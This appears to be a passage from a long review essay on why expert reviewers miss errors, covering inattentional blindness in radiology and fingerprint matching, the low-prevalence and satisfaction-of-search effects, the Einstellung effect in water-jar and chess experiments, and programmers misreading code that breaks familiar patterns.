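Only two of 20 analysts noticed the large gorilla, compared with nine of 20 novices, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the last pair of prints. Over the six pairs, the analysts gave the right answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for novices, and never declared a match between prints from different sources. Robson and Tangen conclude that the analysts missed the gorilla because of their expertise, since ignoring pressure marks is part of their skill at matching prints.

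The result is not very secure. The difference was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison, not those who described it when asked afterwards. The analysts were also about twice as old as the novices, and some evidence suggests that inattentional blindness increases with age. Robson and Tangen reply that age should then have made the analysts worse at noticing the small gorilla too, but it didn't.

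The effect of experience varies from task to task:

| Task | Unexpected object or event | Noticed by experienced people | Noticed by less experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching lung scans | Gorilla | 4 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Monitoring a patient in a video of surgery | Patient's head moving | 13 of 31 | 38 of 46 |
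| Making a simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 50 of 75 | 42 of 100 |
| Counting basketball passes | Person in a gorilla suit | 15 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

In the surgery video, qualified anaesthetists did worse than medical students despite having more experience. The anaesthetists were probably concentrating on the heart and lungs, while the students were less sure what mattered and so ignored less. The traffic stop is the police experiment mentioned earlier, from Simons and Schlosser (2017), *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*.

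*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, covering 1,153 people. Experts missed the unexpected object 56 per cent of the time and novices 62 per cent. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference. Results varied so much between studies that Ekelund and colleagues could not rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage in any new setting.

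Novices miss at least as much as experts on average, which counts against the idea that expertise causes the misses. It also means that expertise offers little reliable protection. The misses seem to come from focusing on the task, which affects novices and experts alike.

Experiments on surgeons offer more direct evidence of such a drawback. In one that Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model head. Some used an ordinary display, and others used one that drew the outlines of hidden structures over the picture. The outlines made them more accurate, but only one of the 15 who used them noticed a stray screw, compared with seven of the 17 who did not. In another experiment, surgeons watched a video of an operation. Of those told to count instrument movements, 8 per cent noticed a swab left at the edge of the picture, compared with 47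 per cent of those who simply watched.

So the second interpretation fits the evidence better, but it doesn't make the misses acceptable. A fingerprint analyst can ignore a gorilla without harm, but a radiologist who ignores a breast cancer may seriously harm the patient. That doesn't mean radiologists should always search for everything. Megan Mills, a radiologist who worked on the breast cancer study, told the University of Utah that clear information from the referring doctor is key to a correct diagnosis because it makes "the haystack" more manageable. Wu and Wolfe add that many incidental findings turn out to need no action, so reporting them can lead to needless worry and treatment.

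None of these studies measured the trade-off in the way a hospital would need. Researchers would have to randomly assign radiologists to a narrow or a broad instruction, give them the same scans, and count both the nodules and the other abnormalities they found. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many more nodules radiologists would miss if they also looked for breast cancers.

### What carries over to documents and code

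People also overlook misplaced material when they read. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors three minutes with each of four written radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For some doctors, it described normal pupils, which are checked in a bedside examination, not on a body scan. For the others, it was a warning not to blink, quoted from the television series *Doctor Who*. Only 21.7 per cent of the first group noted the misplaced sentence, compared with 75 per cent of the second. Senior doctors did not do significantly better than trainees.

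The first figure is probably too low. The doctors were listing abnormalities, and some may have noticed the line about pupils but left it out because it described a normal finding. Even so, most doctors caught an absurd sentence in a report, while most radiologists missed an absurd object in a lung scan. A likely reason is that readers have to make sense of each sentence, whereas someone searching for nodules can pass over a shape without interpreting it. The sentence about pupils sounded like something a doctor would write, so readers could overlook it, just as people overlook the name Moses in the question about the ark.

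Instructions have a similar effect on code review. Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, ran an online experiment in which 150 people, most of them with at least three years' professional experience, reviewed code that contained security flaws. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a flaw. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected flaw, although many others found it once the researchers told them it was there. Some of that gain may have come from reviewers being more willing to report a suspicion, since they have less reason to fear a false alarm when they know a flaw exists. But it also suggests that many reviewers knew enough to find the flaw and weren't looking for it.

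The miss rates from these experiments do not carry over to document checking. The radiologists had one stated target, while people who check a document are often just asked to look it over. A gorilla or a 9-centimetre tumour is also obvious once someone points to it, whereas a wrong figure in a report looks just like a right one until the reader compares it with the source. A reviewer can therefore look directly at the wrong figure and still miss the error, however broad the instructions.

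## How rare errors and early finds cut the search short

The number of errors a reviewer expects affects how long she searches and how sure she must be before reporting one. When errors are rare, reviewers miss a larger share of them, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Finding one error can also make a reviewer more likely to miss the next, which radiologists call satisfaction of search.

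### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search displays for a target. When they cut the share of displays containing the target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Only the target's frequency had changed, so the volunteers must have searched or judged differently.

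Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to only about 1 per cent, and none of the specialists reported noticing the added cases. Nine months later, six of the specialists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. Specialists missed 30 per cent of these cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers.

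The specialists had 5 to 30 years' experience and could find the cancers they had missed. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues could not avoid changing the setting as well as the prevalence. Radiologists would have noticed if the researchers had added enough cancers to make them common in the clinic, and a laboratory test with 1 per cent prevalence would have required thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they think they are reading real patients' scans, which would reduce misses in the clinic. The "laboratory effect" study also found that radiologists did better in the clinic, so the change of setting probably doesn't explain the extra misses.

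How often each kind of target appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Lack of practice may explain some of this gap, because players had hardly ever seen the rarest items. A reviewer could likewise stay alert to common slips but miss a kind of error that almost never occurs.

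### Stopping early or reporting less

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, propose that people who search for rare targets give up sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. In one experiment, they gradually raised and lowered the frequency of targets over 1,000 trials. When targets were rarer, people answered faster that there was no target and were less willing to report one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) did not change.

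A habit of saying no does not seem to explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this explanation with a simulated baggage search in which 98 per cent of the bags contained a target. If habit were the cause, people should have rushed to say yes. They raised more false alarms, but their yes answers were no faster than usual, and they took much longer to decide that a bag contained no target.

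Other studies suggest that the stricter standard for reporting matters most. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's standard for reporting them was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The shift in standard was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices.

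Stopping early should also reduce d′, because a reviewer can't tell errors from sound text in passages she hasn't read. Suppose a reviewer who reads everything catches 80 per cent of errors and flags 10 per cent of sound items. If she reads only half of each item, she will catch about 40 per cent and flag about 5 per cent, and her d′ will fall from 2.12 to 1.39. Most of the studies did not find such a drop.

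Experiments that changed the question give more direct evidence. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which people picked the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The prevalence effect disappeared. It returned when another team asked people to pick an item and then decide whether it was a target. This suggests that people can often pick out a rare target but then decide that it isn't one.

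Some misses still happen because people never look at the target. Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for two letters, each of which appeared on about a tenth of the trials. The students missed 32 per cent of the letters, and had never looked at just over half of the ones they missed. In the mammogram study, radiologists were less willing to report a cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory, but they may also have been less able to tell which mammograms showed cancer. Calculated from the group averages, c was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, while d′ was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. With only 100 readings in the clinic, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

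Researchers can be more confident about the direction of the shift than its size. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that striking results were more likely to be published. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to be included.

### Feedback and bursts of frequent targets

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every answer whether they were right makes the prevalence effect larger. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people may not become stricter at all about what counts as a target. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time, they even start counting more borderline cases as targets when clear ones become scarce.

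Reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect on them. But instructions can also shape their expectations. *Great expectations* reports that when people receive no feedback, small differences in the initial instructions greatly affect how they search.

Feedback is more useful when it comes with frequent targets. In 2007, Wolfe and another group of colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

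Becker and colleagues repeated this test with 102 students, who looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. They added 50 displays with feedback, either in a burst, with a T in half of them, or scattered through the session, with a T in all of them. Both methods helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

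In a second experiment, however, students looked for both Ts and Os, and for some of them the added displays contained only one of the two letters. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the added displays, which may explain the result. A burst of obvious typos might therefore do little to help a reviewer find an invented reference.

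In another experiment, the added displays helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that appeared in most of them. This suggests that people improve mainly because they come to expect that letter more often.

Other ways of making people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that feedback on where people had looked helped in only one of its experiments. Removing error-free cases before the review may not help much either. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports Wolfe's calculation for breast screening, where about 0.4 per cent of patients have cancer. If software safely removed half of all cases, the share with cancer would rise to only 0.8 per cent.

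### When a better source still leaves fewer errors

When a source of drafts improves, the reviewer may start to miss a larger share of the errors that remain. The result depends on both rates:

errors left per 1,000 items = 1,000 × error rate × miss rate

Suppose a source improves from one error in 10 items to one in 200, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 12 to 30 per cent. The miss rates come from the mammogram study, but the table is a hypothetical example of document review. It assumes that no item contains more than one error.

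| Error rate of the source | Errors per 1,000 items | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 12% | 88 | 12 |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 30% | 35 | 15 |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 200, with no errors caught | 5 | 100% | 0 | 5 |

Lowering the error rate to one in 200 reduces the errors left after review from 12 to 1.5. Even a reviewer who caught nothing would leave only 5. In general, a better source leaves fewer errors if its error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises. Here the error rate falls by a factor of 20 and the miss rate rises by a factor of only 2.5.

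A smaller improvement can leave more errors than before. If the source improves only to one error in 20 and the miss rate still rises to 30 per cent, 15 errors remain instead of 12. A rise that large seems unlikely after such a small change, because Caruso and colleagues found that people's cut-off shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger.

The baggage game suggests that backfiring is more plausible for very rare errors. Suppose one kind of error falls from 10 to 1.5 per 1,000 items, and detection falls from 92 to 27 per cent, as it did between the common and the rarest items in the game. The number of missed errors per 1,000 items would rise from 0.8 to about 1.1. This is only a rough illustration, because the game's figures cover ranges of frequencies, but it shows that the two changes can nearly cancel out.

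The reviewer's work also becomes less productive. With the original source, she catches one error for every 11 items she reads. With the better source, which has one error in 200 items, she has to read about 286 to catch one. That may still be worthwhile if the errors are serious, since these counts ignore how much harm each error does. The organisation would also lose the benefit if the better source led it to produce more than eight times as many items, because more errors would then get past review than before.

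### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists first described satisfaction of search in the 1960s. They thought that a reader who found one abnormality felt satisfied with the diagnosis and stopped looking. According to Adamo and colleagues, about 30 years passed before anyone tested this explanation. Researchers added an artificial nodule to copies of chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality. Radiologists were more likely to miss the real abnormality when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the images with the nodule as on those without it, so early stopping did not seem to be the cause.

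So researchers considered two other explanations. A first find may lead people to look for more of the same and overlook anything different. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second targets when both were identical, but they still missed some. Or the first find may take up attention and memory. In one experiment, people were better at finding a second target if the first disappeared once found. People are also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it within about half a second of the first.

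*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence for early stopping. The researchers hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 volunteers to find them all. Each picture had up to two faces, and where there were two, one was easy to see and the other hard. Volunteers found 58 per cent of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48 per cent of those that appeared with an easy one.

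Volunteers who found the easy face but missed the hard one gave up after searching for 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when the hard face was alone and they missed it. Those who gave up soonest after finding an easy face also tended to show the largest satisfaction-of-search effect. Earlier studies may have missed early stopping because they measured total time, including the time spent examining and reporting the first find. Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted the reporting time.

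Stopping early may have been sensible in this task. Of the 60 pictures, 48 contained at least one face but only 12 contained two, so volunteers who had found nothing had good reason to keep looking, and those who had found one face would usually have found them all. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. Satisfaction of search may therefore be partly another effect of expecting few errors.

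Expertise didn't prevent the effect in the forest pictures. Eighteen radiologists and trainee radiologists found 69 per cent of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50 per cent of those that appeared with an easy one. The group was too small to show whether they were more susceptible than the volunteers, and they were looking for faces rather than disease.

Proofreaders also show satisfaction of search. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019) describes the first eye-tracking test of the effect in proofreading. In the full results, published in 2021, people looked for typos in lists of words arranged in a straight line or scattered over the screen, and they were more likely to miss a typo if they had already found one. After the first find, they also responded faster, spent less time on the second typo and looked back at it less often. This fits the original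 idea that people search less thoroughly once they have found something. But word lists lack the connected meaning of ordinary prose, where the effect could be stronger or weaker.

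## How a familiar solution hides a better one: water jars and chess

Just as finding one error can make a reviewer miss the next, a familiar solution that comes to mind first can stop people from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins gave the classic demonstration in 1942, using arithmetic problems about jars of water.

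### Luchins's jars

In each problem, people have three jars of known capacity and must measure out a target amount. For example, if the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins's volunteers solved five problems that all needed this method.

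They then faced problems with two solutions. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3 = 20. After these, they faced a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Only the short method solves it (28 − 3 = 25), because the practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80 per cent of the trained volunteers missed the short method on the two-way problems. When only the short method would work, 64 per cent failed to solve the problem, compared with 5 per cent of a control group that had skipped the practice problems.

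The result for the two-way problems is less damning than it looks, because the long method still gives the right answer. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, objected that a practised solver needs only a few seconds to use the long method and would probably take longer to discover the short one. But this objection doesn't explain why most people failed the last problem, where the long method didn't work.

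Some volunteers may also have thought they were supposed to use the method they had practised. One complained to Luchins, "You did not teach us that method" (quoted in Pope-Caldwell and Washburn, 2022, *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*). People whom Luchins had warned "Don't be blind" used the short method more often.

Luchins also believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this with 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems.

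| Practice problems | Used the short method on both two-way problems | Solved the problem that needs the short method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem made most students overlook the short method, but many failed the last problem only after much more practice. After five practice problems, every student still solved the last problem, whereas most of Luchins's volunteers had failed it. The groups with practice averaged only 12 students, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Time pressure might explain some of it, since Shulman reports that Luchins's volunteers relied more on the long method when they had to hurry. The basic effect holds up well, but Luchins's figure of 64 per cent doesn't seem to be typical.

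### A mate that hides a shorter mate

Solving a few jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert. Chess is a better test of expertise because players have ratings that measure their strength. The scale Bilalić and colleagues used has an average of 1500 points and a standard deviation of 200.

In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave six chess players positions that contained both a familiar solution and a better one. They chose the better one only 11 per cent of the time. A matched group saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69 per cent found the better one.

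Bilalić and colleagues developed this design with 34 stronger players. Their position contained a smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players commonly learn. The attacker sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, and then gives checkmate with a knight. The position also contained a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The researchers asked the players for the shortest win, set no time limit, and had them think aloud.

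All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, as did three of the six international masters (the next title down) and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters found it.

The researchers then showed the players who had missed the three-move mate a nearly identical position, with one black bishop moved to a square from which it could stop the smothered mate. Every player now found the three-move mate, so they had the knowledge to find it the first time. Studying the first position may have helped them, but a later experiment with separate groups produced the same result.

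In a second experiment, 36 different experts had up to five minutes to find the best move in four other positions. In both experiments, the researchers also gave weaker players the versions without the familiar solution, to see how weak a player had to be to do as badly as an expert distracted by it. The table pairs each group of experts with players about three standard deviations below them. For the four other positions, the top row also includes grandmasters.

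| Experts, familiar solution available | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Three-move mate: experts / weaker players | Four other positions: experts / weaker players |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | Class A | 50% / 63% | 92% / 91% |
| Masters | Class B | 18% / 13% | 69% / 66% |
| Candidate masters | Class C (average) | 0% / 0% | 35% / 47% |

The familiar solution therefore made the experts perform roughly like players rated 600 points lower. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 points in 100 games.

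The first experiment alone would not support such a precise estimate. Its groups had 6 to 11 players, and two groups that score zero may still differ greatly in ability. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it used four positions and larger groups of experts.

Players also underestimated the effect. The researchers showed 12 other experts both solutions to the first problem and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted that 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find it, but the actual figures were 50, 18 and 0 per cent. Knowing the answer made it hard for them to imagine missing it, and someone who judges a reviewer after learning about a missed error may also underestimate how easy it was to miss.

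### Looking for alternatives in the wrong place

The players who missed the shorter mate said they had looked for one. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked eye movements to see where players looked. One group of candidate masters got the original position, and another got the version without the smothered mate. Some squares mattered for only one of the two solutions, so the time a player spent looking at them indicated which solution the player was considering.

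None of the first group found the shorter mate, and all of the second group did. The first group kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter mate. The second group spread their attention more evenly at first, then focused on the important squares shortly before announcing the solution.

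Players in the first group were sincere when they said they had searched. In Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, two of the researchers describe telling players that the first position had contained the shorter mate. One insisted that it must have been a different problem: "I would have noticed such a simple solution." The group had only five players, according to the article.

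Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), explain the result in terms of attention. Familiar features of a problem call up a known method, which directs the player's attention to information that fits it. As the player notices more support for this first idea and little that points to another, the idea seems even better. The distraction can last even when the familiar solution is no longer available. Experts who had first tried the original position took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate in the altered one, while similar players who saw only the altered position took 37 seconds.

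Eye movements alone can't establish the cause. Players may miss the alternative because they keep looking at the smothered mate, or they may keep looking there because they have no other idea. Those who find a better solution will look at the relevant squares once they have found it.

Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, studied people's eye movements before they reported a better solution. They gave 60 students a version of the jar task with five jars and 50 problems that could be solved in two ways. Students who eventually found the shorter method had already been giving more attention to numbers that the practised method didn't use. This difference was absent at the start and appeared as the students repeated the practised method. Those who found nothing better had apparently narrowed their attention while the old method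 was still working.

But Pope-Caldwell and Washburn found that people can look at a shortcut and still not use it. They taught 67 students to click two squares and then a triangle. On half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and students could click it straight away. They looked at its location more often when it was visible, but only seven of the 67 used the shortcut on more than half of these trials.

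The researchers then showed 34 of the students a video of the shortcut. Twenty-four then used it most of the time, but ten did not. These ten can't have missed it through lack of attention. Some may have thought skipping steps was against the rules, since the computer had marked any wrong click as an error during training.

So attention explains only part of the Einstellung effect. In the terms Kundel and colleagues used for missed nodules, the chess players' failure resembles a search error, while the students who ignored a shortcut they had seen made something closer to a decision error. Telling reviewers where to look should help more with search errors than with decision errors.

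Researchers have also found the effect in mathematics, engineering design and word puzzles. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) gave people six letters, with three grouped in the middle, and asked for a five-letter word that used all three middle letters. For example, if the middle letters were "owl" and the others were r, d and k, the answer would be "world". People did better when the middle letters were in an order that did not spell a word, even though the puzzle was otherwise the same.

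### Whether expertise makes people rigid

Some psychologists argue that experts become set in their ways because their skills are so automatic. Bilalić and colleagues review several experiments that seem to support this. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep rule changes, although they still played better. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association test when the clues suggested baseball terms. In another study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, although a more controlled replication found the opposite.

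Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested people outside their expertise. Knowing about baseball doesn't make someone an expert at word association, and bridge with new rules is partly a new game.

In the researchers' own experiments, which used chess problems, the strongest players were the least affected. The researchers also gave the smothered-mate position to some players below candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter solution. So there was no sign that becoming a better player made anyone more likely to miss it.

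In the second experiment, stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately, before the familiar one could distract them. In three of the four positions, grandmasters and international masters did so about two-thirds of the time. When they didn't, they still found the best move in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters. Players who found the best move had spent no longer looking for it than equally strong players who did not, so they did not succeed by trying harder.

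The skill a player needs to escape the effect depends on the problem. The second experiment included a fifth, easier position, where all the candidate masters found the best move despite the familiar one. Fewer than half of the average players found it, but all of them did once the researchers removed the familiar move.

Even grandmasters can fail on harder problems. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave 12 specialists in a particular opening three similar positions. A well-known plan worked in the first. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which ruled the plan out. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. All 12 players solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, but none of the other seven players did. Most players had considered the right plan and rejected it. A reviewer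 could similarly reject a sound argument because it resembles one that failed before. But the researchers had no control group that saw only the third position, so they can't separate the effect of the earlier positions from the difficulty of the third.

These results count against the claim that expertise makes people rigid, but they don't show that the best players generally resist their first ideas. Only six grandmasters tried the smothered-mate problem, so their perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of little more than half. The strongest players may have succeeded because they know the rarer pattern so well that it comes to mind despite the familiar one. Even without the smothered mate to distract them, international masters found the shorter solution in an average of 23 seconds, while candidate masters took 120.

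The Scientific American article suggests that greater expertise in any field, including medicine, makes people less prone to cognitive bias. The chess results can't support such a broad claim, because chess players soon find out when a move fails, while a radiologist may never learn about a missed tumour. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, more experienced radiologists were no more likely to notice the breast cancer.

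### When the familiar move is a blunder

In most of these problems, the familiar solution was good enough to win, but a reviewer is more worried about solutions that are wrong. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared both cases. It tracked the eye movements of 17 expert players and 17 novices (unrated but active club players), who had up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position.

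Four of the positions seemed to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but the defending pieces prevented it. In the first, the familiar attacking move was still good, but a move elsewhere was better. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened the player's position.

In the first position, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar move. In the other three positions, no expert chose the blunder, and most novices avoided it too.

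The experts thought of the blunders but avoided them. Across the four positions, they took an average of 0.4 seconds to look at the corner with the familiar move, and most players said they had considered that move first. In the positions where the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices gradually looked away from that corner. In the first position, the players who chose the familiar move kept looking there, while the experts who found the best move gradually turned to the rest of the board.

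Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players who work out what happens next see that it fails and so have a reason to look for another. If the move is merely second best, players don't get that reason to keep looking.

The comparison is imperfect because only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three where the familiar move was a blunder. Players may have become more suspicious of apparent checkmates as they went along, or the best moves in the later positions may have been easier to find. Still, the 17 experts made 51 choices in the three blunder positions and never chose the familiar move.

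The feedback also depends on the player working out the consequences correctly. Two of the eight experts who chose the familiar move in the first position had not ruled out checkmate, although the defending pieces prevented it. One admitted afterwards that he had been wrong to think the move gave mate. Because the move was still good, nothing happened to expose their error.

Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment included a more serious exception. According to a footnote, the familiar move in one of the four positions led to a forced loss. The experts did worse on this position than on the others, with only 75 per cent of the grandmasters and international masters and 13 per cent of the candidate masters finding the best move. Elsewhere, the paper describes all the familiar moves as leading to a clear advantage, so it is unclear how bad this one was. But the result suggests that experts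 avoid a familiar mistake only when they can see why it fails.

The Einstellung effect therefore explains missed improvements more directly than missed gross errors. A reviewer who reads a competent analysis may never think of a simpler method or a better comparison, because nothing prompts her to look for one. Similarly, programmers may not look for a better design when their code already passes its tests. An absurd conclusion, by contrast, gives the reviewer a reason to question the method.

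A familiar approach could hide a real error as well as a better option when the error has no obvious consequences, but the chess experiments did not test this. A chess player normally checks a move by imagining the opponent's reply. But someone reading a report can accept a standard statistical test without checking whether it suits the data, and the report will read just as well if the test is unsuitable.

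Both research teams suggest that the same bias may contribute to satisfaction of search. The two failures are similar but may have different causes. The chess players kept searching but looked in the wrong place, whereas Hollingworth and colleagues' volunteers stopped searching sooner after finding an easy face.

Another difference is that the chess players thought of the familiar solution themselves, while a reviewer usually starts with someone else's. Research on memory suggests that ideas supplied by others can also make it harder to think of alternatives. Bilalić and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recalled fewer American states if they were first shown some as examples. If a draft has the same effect, reviewers might think of more alternatives by sketching their own answer before reading it. But recalling states is very different from judging a report, and nobody in these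 experiments had to review another person's solution.

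## What programmers expect of code, and the bugs they miss

A programmer who reads code has to judge a solution somebody else chose. Experienced programmers do this partly by recognising standard patterns, such as a loop that adds up a list of numbers, and they can misread a line that breaks the pattern. Several experiments support this, but there is much less evidence on whether a programmer's first idea about a bug keeps them from seeing the real cause.

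### Reading code by its patterns

Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some experience of Python to work out what ten short programs would print. In outline, one program did this:

```
short_x = the numbers in x between 2 and 10
short_y = the numbers in y between -2 and 9
shared  = the numbers that are in both x and y
```

The last line compares the original lists, not the shortened ones, so the correct result is 8, 9 and 0. But 22 per cent of the participants answered only 8, which is what the shortened lists have in common. One participant later explained that comparing the shortened lists had seemed the next logical step. The odds of making this mistake rose by 44 per cent with each year of Python experience, even though more experienced participants scored higher overall.

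Researchers call these standard patterns plans or schemas. In *Expert Programming Knowledge*, Détienne describes how programmers recognise a plan from a few typical features and fill in the rest from memory. She asked experienced programmers to read programs one instruction at a time and say what they expected next. For example, when they saw a variable called "I" start at 1, they predicted that a later line would add 1 to it.

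In *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983) tested what happens when a program departs from the usual plan. They gave 91 people who had studied programming for at least two semesters a program with one line missing. The program reads numbers until it reaches 99999, which marks the end of the list, and then works out their average. Half the group saw a conventional version:

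```
sum = 0
count = ?
repeat
    read a number
    if it is not 99999, add it to sum and add 1 to count
until the number is 99999
average = sum / count
```

The other half saw a version that adds the 99999 to the sum as well, and makes up for this by starting the sum at −99999:

```
sum = -99999
count = ?
repeat
    read a number
    add it to sum and add 1 to count
until the number is 99999
average = sum / count
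```

In the second version, the count has to start at −1, because the program also counts the end marker. If the input is 4, 6 and the end marker 99999, the sum ends at 10 and the count at 2, which gives the right average of 5. If the count starts at 0, as counts usually do, it ends at 3 and the average is 3.33.

Of the 47 people given the conventional version, 37 filled in the right line, compared with only three of the 44 given the other version. Those three took almost four minutes on average, while the 41 who got it wrong took about 2.4 minutes, hardly longer than people took to solve the conventional version.

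The second version is also harder to work out, so difficulty could explain some of the gap. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, used the same kind of test to compare experts with novices. Their two studies involved 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry, according to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015). Détienne reports that the experts did better overall, but their scores fell more than the novices' when programs broke the conventions. If the unconventional programs had only been harder, both groups' scores should have fallen by about the same amount. The novices' scores were lower to begin with and had less room to fall, which may explain part of the difference. But the experts also tended to fill in the line a conventional program would have had, which suggests that they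 were relying on the usual plan.

Détienne also describes an earlier experiment in which experts remembered programs better than novices did. When the researchers scrambled the order of the lines, this advantage disappeared.

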